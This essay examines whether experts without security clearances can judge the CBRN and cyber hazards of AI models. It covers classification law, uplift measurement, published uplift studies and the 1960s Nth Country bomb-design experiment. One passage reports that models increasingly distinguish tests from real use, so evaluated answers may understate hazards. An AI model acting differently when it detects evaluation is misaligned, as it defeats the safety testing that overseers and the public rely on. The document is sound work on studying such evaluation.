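# Whether experts without security clearances can judge the hazards of AI models

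## Clearances, public knowledge and the measurement of uplift

Before release, companies that build the most capable AI models test whether a model would help someone cause mass harm through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or attacks on computer systems. Software can do part of the testing, but a person who knows the hazard eventually has to read the model's output and judge how dangerous it is. Companies act on these judgements. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing a biological weapon.

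Some of the knowledge relevant to judging an AI model's hazards is secret, and only people with a security clearance may see it. Few of them are experts in the hazard at issue. Many more scientists know the same fields from the open literature, which is everything lawfully available to the public, such as papers, patents, textbooks and declassified reports. Can those scientists judge the hazards in place of their cleared colleagues?

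### What a clearance gives

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level, if their work requires it. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak would do.

A person with a clearance may see classified information only if their work requires it. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a person must have a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before seeing a classified document. Need to know is a finding that the person requires this specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". The clearance establishes only eligibility. The White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which sets the terms of eligibility, requires whoever already holds the information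 to verify a colleague's clearance, make sure that the need exists, and challenge requests that look unfounded. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not entitle a nuclear weapons designer to see the files of a biodefence programme, and the designer may know no more about that subject than the public does.

Because access must serve a governmental function, a company can't obtain classified information for a test of its own model's dangers just by hiring someone with a clearance. An official has to decide that the test serves a public purpose and that this person needs particular files for it. A government can also run the test itself. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House order of June 2026, requires US agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities. The 1995 order lets an agency clear its outside experts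 and consultants, and it allows eligibility for one-time participation in a classified project, with a fixed end date. The background investigation still comes first, and as a rule only US citizens qualify. A foreign scientist with special expertise can get limited access to a specific project if the agency has compelling reasons, but never above the level that the United States would release to the scientist's own country.

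The order's standards for eligibility cover loyalty, honesty, discretion, sound judgement and freedom from conflicting allegiances. They do not cover technical skill, so a person who knows no biology can meet all of them.

### Secrets by decision, and Restricted Data

Most American secrets begin with an official's decision. Under the 2009 order, an official with classification authority must find that the government owns, produced or controls the information, that it belongs to one of eight listed categories, and that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can describe. One category is weapons of mass destruction. Another is vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, which would cover much secret knowledge about cyberattacks. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must leave the information unclassified. Secrets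 of this kind expire, normally after 10 years and at most after 25, though key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer.

If a university virologist finds something alarming in her own laboratory, without government money or direction, her result is not classified. Her government may know more than she does, but it cannot use this order to classify her result unless it first gains control of it.

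Information about nuclear weapons follows different rules. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data. The Energy Department's current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has since removed from the category. Information that meets this definition is covered without an official having to classify it. Officials long read the definition to mean that such information was secret from the moment it existed, or "born classified", whether a government laboratory or a private firm had produced it. Restricted Data is also exempt from automatic declassification, according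 to the Department of Energy's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD)* (2010), so its secrecy does not lapse with time.

"Born classified" overstates present practice. In 2006, the DOE Office of Classification complained in *CommuniQué*, its newsletter for people who apply classification rules, that the phrase persisted, and offered "may be classified upon review" as a replacement. By then the government had declassified large areas of nuclear science and listed the remaining secrets in guides, so new information that nobody had yet ruled on was rare. When such information appeared, staff had to protect it while the office's director decided, within 90 days, whether it was Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations, as in force in August 2026, still treats new information that meets the definition as Restricted Data until the director decides. For information that private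 parties generate without a government contract, however, the regulations require a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy and a public notice that the decision exists.

These provisions are hard to reconcile when an AI company's model writes something new about bombs. The presumption seems to cover the answer because it meets the definition, but a signature seems necessary because a private firm produced it. The case is simpler if the model merely repeats something the government has already classified, because a leak does not automatically declassify anything.

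Officials also start from two lists of presumptions, which give a fair idea of what an uncleared physicist can know. They presume that detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives should be secret, along with the critical steps in making the material. They presume that basic physics and chemistry, the generic effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of the production processes can be public.

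Restricted Data covers only nuclear matters, so the law probably keeps more of the relevant knowledge from uncleared experts for some hazards than for others. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research done outside government. However, they expect courts to see such classification as a prior restraint on speech, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

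Another provision limits what the two groups can learn from each other. A person with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of anything in the open literature that may be Restricted Data, because the comment could do more damage than the publication did. An uncleared physicist who publishes a sensitive detail will therefore not learn from cleared colleagues whether it is correct.

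### Clearance and expertise

Whether someone has a clearance and whether that person understands a hazard are separate facts, and all four combinations occur.

| | Expert in the hazard | Not an expert in the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleared** | A physicist at a weapons laboratory who works with current design data | A security officer at the same laboratory who guards the files |
| **Not cleared** | A university virologist who works from published papers | A software engineer at an AI company who runs the tests |

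The physicist is a cleared specialist, meaning someone with expertise in a hazard, a current clearance, and actual access to the classified information on it. The virologist is an uncleared expert, who has the expertise but works from public knowledge. A cleared specialist needs all three qualifications. The physicist would be no more useful than the security officer on a panel about pathogens, because his expertise is in a different hazard. A clearance without a need to know would not give the virologist access to classified information, so she would still be judging from the same papers as before.

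A retired weapons designer fits none of the cells well. He is a formerly cleared expert who still remembers some of what he saw and is not allowed to disclose it. Under the 1995 order, his access ended when he no longer needed it, and under the 2009 order, he could not take classified documents with him. An agency can restore a lapsed eligibility without a new investigation if the last one is less than five years old and certain other conditions hold. If he is shown a model's answer, he may recognise that it is right because he once read the classified report, but he cannot say so. His classified knowledge also ends at the date he left.

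Experts who used to hold clearances complicate comparisons between cleared and uncleared groups. If a company counts them as uncleared, it cannot tell how well the panel would have done with public knowledge alone, because some of the panel's skill may come from remembered secrets. Counting them as cleared would add people who have not seen a classified file in years to the cleared group. Their results should therefore be recorded separately.

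### From a model's answer to a decision

What all these people have to judge is uplift: the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI model, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the same person could do without the model, usually with a search engine and other public sources. In a trial with two similar groups of people, one with the model and one without, uplift is a subtraction:

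uplift = share who succeed with the model − share who succeed without it

If 9 people in 20 succeed with the model and 6 in 20 without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The uplift is zero if the same share succeed either way, however accurate the model's answers were. Nobody can run this trial with a real weapon, so assessors often read the model's answers and estimate how much they would help.

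Suppose that a famous bakery keeps the recipe for its house loaf secret, and that the authorities would prefer nobody else baked it. An AI developer asks its model how a beginner with a home oven could reproduce the loaf. The answer recommends strong flour, a long cold rise and steam in the first minutes of baking. It also includes the claim that the bakery brushes the dough with malt syrup.

A professional baker who has never worked at the bakery reads the answer and marks it from 0 to 3 on four points. The flour, the rise and the steam are right, but they are in any good cookbook, so they add nothing to the baseline. She has never seen the malt syrup in print, but it is plausible, so she gives it partial credit. She takes a mark off for usability because a beginner told to knead until the dough feels ready does not know what that feels like. Recognizing that feel is tacit knowledge, a practical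 skill that people learn by doing or from colleagues and that is hard to write down. An employee of the bakery who then marks the same answer knows that the malt syrup is correct and that nobody has published it.

| | Outside baker | Bakery employee |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 3 |
| Completeness | 2 | 2 |
| Advance over the baseline | 1 | 3 |
| Usable by a beginner | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7** | **10** |

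A single fact accounts for the whole difference between the employee's judgment and the outsider's. They agree on usability, because the locked recipe doesn't include the feel of the dough, and years of baking qualify someone to judge it. The baseline is only partly public. Anyone can list what the cookbooks contain, but the employee may know whether a cookbook's version produces this loaf, while the outsider may have to guess.

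She could settle the malt question by baking, which would give her ground truth, the fact against which a judgement is checked. Assessors of weapons mostly cannot do the equivalent, and the employee's counterpart may have to keep his reasons to himself, because under a 2009 White House order a paraphrase of classified information has the same classification as its source. Both readers also face a problem that a clearance does not solve. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so the answer being judged may be less hazardous than the one a customer would get.

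The marks matter because the developer has tied a decision to them. Suppose it has announced in advance that it will add a filter that refuses such questions if the total is 6 or more. Both readers' totals would then require the filter. If the threshold were 8, the outside baker's total would allow the model to be released without a filter, while the employee's would still require one.

### What "stand in" can mean

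The question is whether an uncleared expert can substitute for a cleared specialist in judging how much uplift a model gives on a particular hazard. "Substitute" has three meanings here, and an expert can meet one but not another.

The most demanding standard is reaching the same verdict. The outside baker would have had to arrive at 10, or close to it, for the right reasons, and she did not. To find out how often uncleared experts manage this, someone has to give cleared and uncleared experts the same answers to score separately, then compare the scores, which requires permission to see both sets.

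Reaching a verdict good enough for the decision requires less of her. Her verdict was good enough with the line at 6 but not with the line at 8, though she knew the same amount about bread in both cases. The wording of the developer's rule also matters. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out meaningful help, and under a rule like that, an honest "I can't tell about the malt syrup" is enough to trigger the filter. Her ignorance then inconveniences the company but does not harm the public. This holds only if she knows where her knowledge ends, because if she is sure that malt syrup is nonsense and says so, the answer goes through.

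Screening means sorting cases before a cleared specialist sees them. Out of 200 answers, she might discard those that are plainly wrong or that repeat the cookbooks, and pass the remaining 15 to the employee. If she passes him a harmless answer, she wastes a few minutes of his time. If she discards a dangerous one, nobody looks at it again, so the most important measure is the share of dangerous answers she discards. To measure this, the employee has to read a sample of her discards.

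## The argument that classified knowledge is essential, premise by premise

The case against relying on uncleared experts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging how much uplift a model gives requires certain knowledge about the hazard.
2. A decisive part of that knowledge is classified.
3. Nobody can work out or measure that part from public sources.
4. Therefore uncleared experts cannot stand in for cleared specialists.

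A secret is "decisive" if knowing it would change the decision based on the judgement. For the outside baker, the malt syrup was decisive at a threshold of 8 but not at 6. The same secret can therefore make premise 2 true under one company's rule and false under another's. Even if all three premises hold, they show only that uncleared experts can't completely replace cleared ones. Uncleared experts could still do the parts of the work that need no secrets.

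### What an assessor has to know

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but "certain knowledge" covers several kinds of knowledge. An assessor has to know which steps are hard, whether the model's answer is correct, what help is already available without the model, who the adversaries are and what they can do, how much tacit knowledge the work takes, and how severe the harm would be.

Help with a hard step can raise a beginner's chance of finishing a project much more than help with an easy one. Suppose a project has four steps, and a beginner has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the three easy steps but only a 5 per cent chance of completing the hard one. If the chances are independent, the beginner finishes the project about 3.6 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). A model that guarantees success on one easy step raises this to about 4 per cent, while a model that raises the chance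 on the hard step to 25 per cent raises it to about 18 per cent. An assessor who is wrong about which step is hard will misjudge both models, even after checking every answer correctly.

Correct answers do not guarantee uplift either. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people with little relevant training write attack plans on paper. Some had only a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 68 per cent of the radiological ones. The study counted uplift as material if both new and revised plans showed a statistically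 significant gain over a search engine of at least a tenth of the scale, and only the radiological plans did.

The size of the uplift also depends on who receives the answer. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of practical skill still limits them. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. States may gain relatively less because they are already highly capable, but a small improvement could matter more once they combine it with specialists and private data. Bengio and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly helps experts or people with no expertise.

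Gupta and colleagues gave this part of the judgement to separate graders. Technical experts scored the science, while operational experts scored the chances of carrying out a plan and avoiding arrest. The operational experts had a research background in terrorism and organised crime or long careers in the military, intelligence or police. The two sets of scores often changed independently. In the chemical plans, the model produced no scientific uplift, but the operational scores of revised plans came close to the threshold.

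Tacit knowledge complicates the estimate because models now supply some of it. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. An assessor therefore has to estimate how much practical skill a person would still lack with a model's help. The biosecurity review recommends separately measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure, since a model may help with some of these and still leave a person unable to do the others.

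Severity determines how much a given uplift matters. An extra percentage point in the chance of success matters far more if the result is an epidemic than if it is a contaminated room. Gupta and colleagues fixed severity in advance by requiring every scenario to aim at 100 or more casualties, except the nuclear one, in which success meant acquiring and moving nuclear material.

Few people can judge all of this. A weapons designer with access to every relevant design file may not know how smugglers work, and a retired detective who does may not understand the physics. Premise 1 is true, but it also applies to cleared specialists, who need colleagues for the parts outside their field.

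### How much of that knowledge is secret

The US government publishes its presumptions about nuclear secrecy, as described above, but for the other hazards an outsider has to use the general categories of classification, the history of state weapons programmes, and what researchers report to infer what is secret.

Cyberattacks are the least obvious case. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, writes that offensive tools and techniques are often highly classified, while nations and organisations all have similar defensive technology. But attackers and defenders use many of the same methods. Both look for vulnerabilities, for example, and companies pay testers to break into their networks, so an expert can learn a great deal about attack by working on defence. The best state capabilities still remain hidden, and Lohn adds that few people have the expertise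 to imitate the most skilled attackers in a test.

In the table below, "mostly public" means an expert can answer well from the open literature, ordinary professional experience or lawful tests. "Mostly classified" means the facts needed for a good answer are mainly in government files or known to people who are not allowed to discuss them. Where the table names no source, the rating is based on the reason given, and someone with access to the files might change the rating.

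| Part of the judgement | Nuclear | Radiological | Chemical | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which steps are hard** | Mixed: US rules presume general processes public and critical production steps secret | Mostly public: medicine and industry handle radioactive materials routinely | Mixed: industrial chemistry is public, but some records of state programmes are not | Mixed: civilian research is public, but some records of state programmes are not | Mostly public: attack and defence share many techniques, according to Lohn |
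| **Whether the answer is correct** | Mostly classified: US rules presume detailed designs secret | Mostly public: textbooks cover the physics | Mixed: general chemistry is public, but states can keep weapons data secret | Mixed: general biology is public, but states can keep weapons data secret | Mostly public: running code on an isolated network often settles the matter |
| **What the baseline offers** | Mixed: anyone can read the literature, but people with access may not confirm which claims are right | Mostly public: a search of open sources shows it | Mostly public: a search of open sources shows it | Mostly public: a search of open sources shows it | Mostly public: novices can obtain hacking tools, according to Lohn |
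| **Who the adversaries are and what they can do** | Mostly classified: intelligence agencies hold most knowledge of current programmes and smuggling | Mixed: researchers record past cases, but not every database is open | Mixed: past attacks are public, but data on states' use of AI is often classified, according to Bengio and colleagues | Mixed: the same division as for chemical weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues | Mixed: companies report on attackers, but states hide their best capabilities, according to Lohn |
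| **How much tacit knowledge is needed** | Mostly classified: state weapons programmes hold the practical experience | Mostly public: civilian specialists have comparable skills | Mostly public: civilian chemists have comparable skills | Mostly public: civilian laboratories use comparable skills | Mostly public: professional testers do similar work |
| **How severe the harm would be** | Mostly public: US rules presume generic weapon effects public | Mostly public: radiation medicine is an open field | Mixed: toxicology is public, but some state tests are not | Mixed: epidemiology is public, but some state studies are not | Mixed: past damage is public, but officials can classify weaknesses in infrastructure |

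Premise 2 is most convincing for nuclear weapons, the only hazard with any part marked "mostly classified". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accordingly had specialists from the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), test Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, as Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported. When they later built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, the NNSA gave Anthropic example prompts but withheld the classified material, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

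For the other four hazards, secrecy most affects the part of the judgement that concerns the adversary. The knowledge in the adversary row is not mostly public for any hazard. A cleared virologist's advantage over an uncleared colleague may therefore lie less in virology than in knowing who is trying to obtain a weapon and how far they have got. Even that advantage is uncertain, because need-to-know rules may keep intelligence about a particular group from a scientist who works on vaccines.

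A developer can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which adversary it will test for. Gupta and colleagues gave participants a profile of about a page, based on real types of attacker, and a fixed budget of $7,500 for the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios and $75,000 for the nuclear one. The graders needed no intelligence files to judge whether such a person could succeed. However, the result applies only to people who resemble the profile, and judging whether real adversaries do is partly a job for people with clearances.

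The US government evidently believes that secrets matter for cyber too. The White House order of June 2026 has the director of the National Security Agency decide, using classified benchmarks, which models' cyber capabilities are advanced enough for special treatment. This is limited support for premise 2, because a test can be secret either because its questions rely on classified techniques or because developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen. In the second case, an uncleared expert could have written the questions.

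### Secrets and experiments that nobody may run

In Box 2.3 of their report, Bengio and colleagues discuss the difficulty of assessing biological and chemical risks. They write that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on states' use of AI. Most of the box, though, concerns other obstacles. Researchers who study how AI could help with weapons development, or publish their findings, may inadvertently break national security laws or violate the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaties that ban these weapons. Their results may also be dangerous to share even when sharing them is legal.

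These limits affect realistic uplift studies the most. Researchers therefore often use harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues call these benign proxy tasks. Researchers then have to judge how well success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

Classification and legal limits affect premise 2 differently. A cleared specialist with the right access can look up a classified fact, but if the law prevents an experiment, there may be no result to look up. The treaties bind governments too, so a cleared biologist who wants to know whether a novice with the latest AI model could make a weapon has no completed trials to consult. Records from old state programmes may be useful, but they cannot include observations of people using a model that did not yet exist.

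Companies also withhold results. Bengio and colleagues note that developers report their chemical and biological evaluations in varying detail, and sometimes not at all, because the content is sensitive. They add that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones. A university toxicologist may therefore lack evidence because a company has not published it or because nobody has gathered it, and a security clearance would not help in either case.

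### Who knows the baseline

Premise 3 is that public sources cannot supply the missing knowledge. This is close to the reverse of the truth for the baseline against which a model is judged, because that baseline usually consists of public sources. Gupta and colleagues compare the model with publicly available research and tools, including search engines, the open literature and community forums. Someone who works with these every day may know what they contain better than a cleared specialist does. A specialist who has read both journals and secret reports for 20 years may also struggle to remember which of them a fact came from.

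Developers keep changing the baseline, so keeping up with it takes work. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Anthropic's policy of October 2024 referred to information on the web as of about 2023. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared an early version of the Beam model with Kimi K3, another AI model. An answer could be a large advance over the 2023 web but no advance over Kimi K3. To check, an assessor has to search the web as it was in 2023 and question Kimi K3, and neither task requires a clearance.

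Defenders of the argument can accept all this and still reply that someone who knows the baseline knows only what is new in a model's answer. Whether the new part would work is another matter. If wrong advice neither helps nor harms, the relation is simple:

expected uplift = chance that the new advice is right × gain if it is right

Suppose the malt syrup would raise a beginner's chance of reproducing the loaf by 20 percentage points. The outside baker has never seen it in print, so she knows it is new, but she gives it only an even chance of being right, so her estimate is 10 points. The employee knows it is right, so his estimate is 20. If the model had invented the syrup, he would have estimated zero and she would still have estimated 10. Reading more of what is already public would not improve her estimate.

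The Beam trial had the same limit. Novices used one of the two models to plan work on a single dangerous virus, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The developers acknowledge that the trial could not show whether the protocols would work in practice and did not capture tacit knowledge or laboratory skill. They conclude that neither model gave novices material help, but they also report a small sample and a significant outlier. Such a trial could easily miss a real effect, so it is weak evidence that the models did not help.

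The graders in Gupta and colleagues' study estimated the chance that each plan would succeed, but nobody could ethically carry the plans out, so the study describes these estimates as "projective". If two graders differed by 3 or more points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 or more percentage points on a probability, another expert joined them. An extra opinion can make the average more stable, but it does not show whether the plan would have worked.

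The reply is sound, but it does not show that the missing fact is classified or beyond public reach. Uncleared experts can sometimes obtain ground truth, at least in part, through laboratory trials with harmless organisms or attacks on practice computer networks. In other cases, nobody has it. Premise 3 is most plausible where a government once ran experiments that others cannot lawfully repeat and kept the results secret. Nuclear weapons are the best example, since several states have tested them and kept the detailed data secret. Even for nuclear weapons, calculation may replace some of the missing tests. A US weapons laboratory set out to examine this possibility in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment.

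### A secret assembled from public facts

Premise 3 also assumes that secret knowledge stays out of reach unless someone leaks it. Suppose the bakery's allergy notice lists barley, a malt supplier names the bakery among its customers, and an old newspaper photograph shows an apprentice brushing a loaf. None of these sources mentions malt syrup on the dough, but an AI model infers from all three that the bakery brushes its dough with malt syrup. Its answer contains the secret even though the bakery leaked nothing and the model never saw the recipe.

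This possibility bears on an objection by Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a filter against nuclear secrets has no purpose if the model never had access to them. She is right that a model cannot repeat a file it has not seen, but it might still infer the file's contents. A Canisius University blog post on language models and military classification makes this point, and adds that the new conclusion may be unknown to anyone until the model produces it. The bakery example does not show how often current models do this with real secrets, which is an empirical question.

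If a model did, each assessor would have only part of the knowledge needed to judge it. The outside baker can find the three sources, see that no one has published the conclusion, and estimate how long a patient amateur would have taken to reach it. That estimate is most of what uplift means here. But she does not know whether the conclusion is true. The employee does, but he may never have seen the supplier's customer list, so he could easily assume that someone leaked the recipe, or treat the answer as a huge advance when an amateur could have found it in an afternoon.

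People have done the same thing without AI. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, recounts that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. His case counts against a strict reading of premise 3, because without reading anything secret he produced something the government wanted to keep secret. It does not show that he could judge his own design, because nobody built it and a design on paper can contain mistakes that its designer cannot see.

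Official doctrine is meant to prevent secrets from being available in pieces. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, first published as an article in 1992, the classification specialist Arvin Quist describes what he calls the keystone principle, that officials must not divide a secret so that every piece is unclassified. If a secret emerges when someone merely gathers public pieces, officials probably misjudged at least one of them. To avoid such mistakes, they have to assume that any reader is highly qualified in the field and knows everything already released about it. But a compiler who adds expert judgement contributes something the pieces did not contain, and Quist says that contribution may itself be classified.

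A language model only partly fits Quist's scheme. It is closer to the expert than to the clerk, because a clerk can put a list of public reports in order, but inferring malt syrup from an allergy notice takes some knowledge of baking. Quist's expert knows only one field, however, while a model can connect facts across fields that no single person has mastered. Information that was safe to release to every specialist in its own field may therefore be less safe to release to a model.

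Not all officials accept Quist's rule for simple compilations. A NASA regulation, available in CustomsMobile's *Compilation*, allows the agency to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association that none reveals alone. Quist thinks such rules are hard to apply. He recalls a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo was unclassified but the locations of all 500 were secret, and no one could say whether a list of 23 or 499 locations should be classified.

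Whether information is classified also depends on the hazard. A private model's inference about a virus would normally remain unclassified, like the university virologist's own result. For nuclear information, by contrast, Quist points out that the Restricted Data category does not explicitly require government control. The government classified private nuclear information under this category as recently as 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

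The best-known dispute over such a combination began in 1979, when the government asked a court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Its author, Howard Morland, had used public information and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. The government saw the danger in presenting certain concepts together for the first time, according to the judge's opinion, reproduced by Issues in Internet Law. It also argued that Morland's ability to write the article did not mean that everyone else had the same knowledge. The court granted a preliminary injunction. The magazine's side later replied that the three key concepts were already in the public domain, according to Justia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). In the terms used for AI models, the parties disagreed about whether the baseline was what people had already put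 together, as the government held, or what they could find.

Zhang and Henderson conclude from the case that a model which assembles nuclear weapons information from public sources could well violate the Atomic Energy Act. They acknowledge that the ruling does not bind other courts. The Energy Department's rules also require a written decision for private information, which makes the outcome less certain than they suggest. If they are right, an uncleared physicist who prompts a model to combine nuclear facts and then writes a report on the result might create and communicate Restricted Data, in addition to not knowing whether the model's answer is correct. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and set up a process for evaluating such models, because informal conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for the smaller developers that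 follow them.

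## What a 1960s bomb-design experiment shows about public knowledge

A decade before Phillips, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, gave three young physicists much the same task, with experienced bomb designers available to check their answer. By 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all had nuclear weapons, and analysts wrote about the "Nth country", meaning whichever country came next. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). The laboratory wanted to learn whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear explosive without classified information.

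The experiment was about the hardest possible test of the open literature, because governments guard nuclear weapon design more closely than almost any other technical subject. It is therefore directly relevant to premise 3, that public sources cannot supply the missing knowledge.

### Three physicists and a library

David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working half-time on the experiment in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964 for work with little bearing on bombs. Selden had studied liquid helium. The laboratory's account, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), was edited by a weapons designer and includes the physicists' own recollections of what they knew at the start. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had taught himself some of it for his thesis, and he remembered an exhibit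 that used mousetraps and ping-pong balls to imitate a chain reaction. Selden had tried hard at his interview to show what he knew about the subject, and he was puzzled that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

They did know that a bomb was possible. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, as testifying in 1945 that this had been the big secret.

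*No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) describes the experiment's physicists as "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge", which is a little too strong. They were also unusually able. Frank later suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the work, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, according to the National Security Archive.

The physicists could use any unclassified source, as long as they could identify it. They could also ask the laboratory for calculations and experiments, which its staff would do using only techniques from the open literature. The rules let the physicists assume that any material could be made into any shape, so the experiment did not test manufacturing. It also did not test whether they could obtain the nuclear material.

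A committee of laboratory staff oversaw the work and communicated with the physicists only in writing. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969) explain in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* that an expert can give away a secret with a raised eyebrow. The committee also answered only the exact question asked. Dobson, Selden and Frank compare this to a New Englander who truthfully tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston, without mentioning that the tourist is driving away from Boston.

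Even so, the physicists worked inside a weapons laboratory, and they recorded everything that might have been a leak. Once, a secretary rushed around collecting notices for a seminar because someone had sent them out before declassification. The physicists concluded from the commotion that the seminar's subject mattered to the laboratory. They observed that none of the remarks they had overheard would have been a possible leak coming from someone ignorant of weapon design. The remarks were informative because the speakers knew about weapon design. The rule that forbids people with access to Restricted Data from commenting on published claims guards against such hints.

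Because the physicists had to write everything down, they spent a great deal of time wording their requests. Early on, they postponed or dropped some because they did not want to look foolish in front of senior staff. Frank thought they also missed the benefit of defending their ideas before a larger group of colleagues. Uncleared experts on an AI company's panel can usually argue with each other, but they don't have a weapons laboratory to run calculations for them.

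### Producing a design and judging it

The three physicists put in about three person-years of work over two and a half years. Dobson and Selden submitted the complete report on the final design in December 1966. Nobody built the device, but the laboratory tested it hypothetically in April 1967 by telling the designers to assume that a test had taken place and giving them the results.

The experiment was about producing a design, but the designers also had to judge whether it would work, because they decided when it was good enough to submit. They concluded that it was "credible without a test". They also seem to have had some sense of the limits of their knowledge. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, though they added that further study might change their minds.

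They also used news reports of China's nuclear tests to judge that China might test a thermonuclear weapon within about a year. China exploded its first full hydrogen bomb in June 1967, six months after the date on their report. One correct forecast is weak evidence, but this one was about an adversary, and secrecy usually puts outsiders at the greatest disadvantage in judging adversaries.

The history of their first complete design, from December 1965, is less encouraging. Around that time they thought they could submit a final design after another month or two of calculations. The calculations took much longer and led them to what they called "a completely new level of understanding". They could properly assess the earlier design only after that. They admitted they would have submitted a design at the earlier level if they had known how long the rest would take.

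The designers' judgement did improve with more work on public sources, which counts against premise 3. But that took another year, and they had not known beforehand how much they were missing. An expert who has an afternoon to mark a model's answer is more like the designers in 1965, before that extra year of work.

Two physicists at the laboratory, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique of the final design, which Frank included in the summary report. The laboratory's detailed calculations used computer codes that the designers did not have, and gave different values for two of the designers' numbers. The designers had said that they had little firm information about one important property of the device, and Eby and Germain agreed. Citing an "extreme sensitivity", they concluded that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted" (the yield is the energy that the explosion would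 release).

Government censors removed the numbers before releasing the report, so the two sets of calculations may have differed by a tenth or by a factor of a hundred. Even if the yield estimate was unreliable, the bomb could still have exploded. In the uncensored parts of their critique, Eby and Germain dispute the designers' confidence in that estimate but never say that the device would fail to explode.

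The laboratory's codes had probably been corrected using earlier test explosions, an advantage the designers could not get from a library. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union trust their weapons because they calibrated their equations against thousands of test explosions. If so, calculation can replace only some of the missing tests. The designers could produce a complete design by calculation, but the people best placed to check it were those with the corrected equations.

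### Whether the design would have worked

Popular accounts usually treat the experiment as a plain success. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that a state needs little more than a library, electronics and machined metal parts to design a nuclear weapon, and does not mention the critique. The laboratory's own statement, a remark Dobson remembered decades later, and Wellerstein's reading of the censored report all bear on whether that conclusion is right.

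The laboratory did say that the experiment had succeeded. In the briefing that Dobson and colleagues transcribed, Frank said that the fact that it had succeeded was unclassified, but almost any further detail was secret. The committee had also given the designers a small party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". According to the National Security Archive, a State Department official wrote that the designers had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design", but he had already heard the briefing, so his note is not independent evidence.

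The laboratory told the designers to aim for a "militarily significant yield" but never gave them a number. Its only explanation was that a few such bombs should significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations. A bomb could have fallen well short of the yield they predicted and still met that standard.

Dobson recalled more detail, telling a journalist that after the last briefing at Livermore, Frank took the two designers aside and said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein considers "the same order of magnitude" fairly uninformative. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), so if the phrase means within a factor of ten, the designers' bomb could have yielded anywhere from 1.5 to 150 kilotons.

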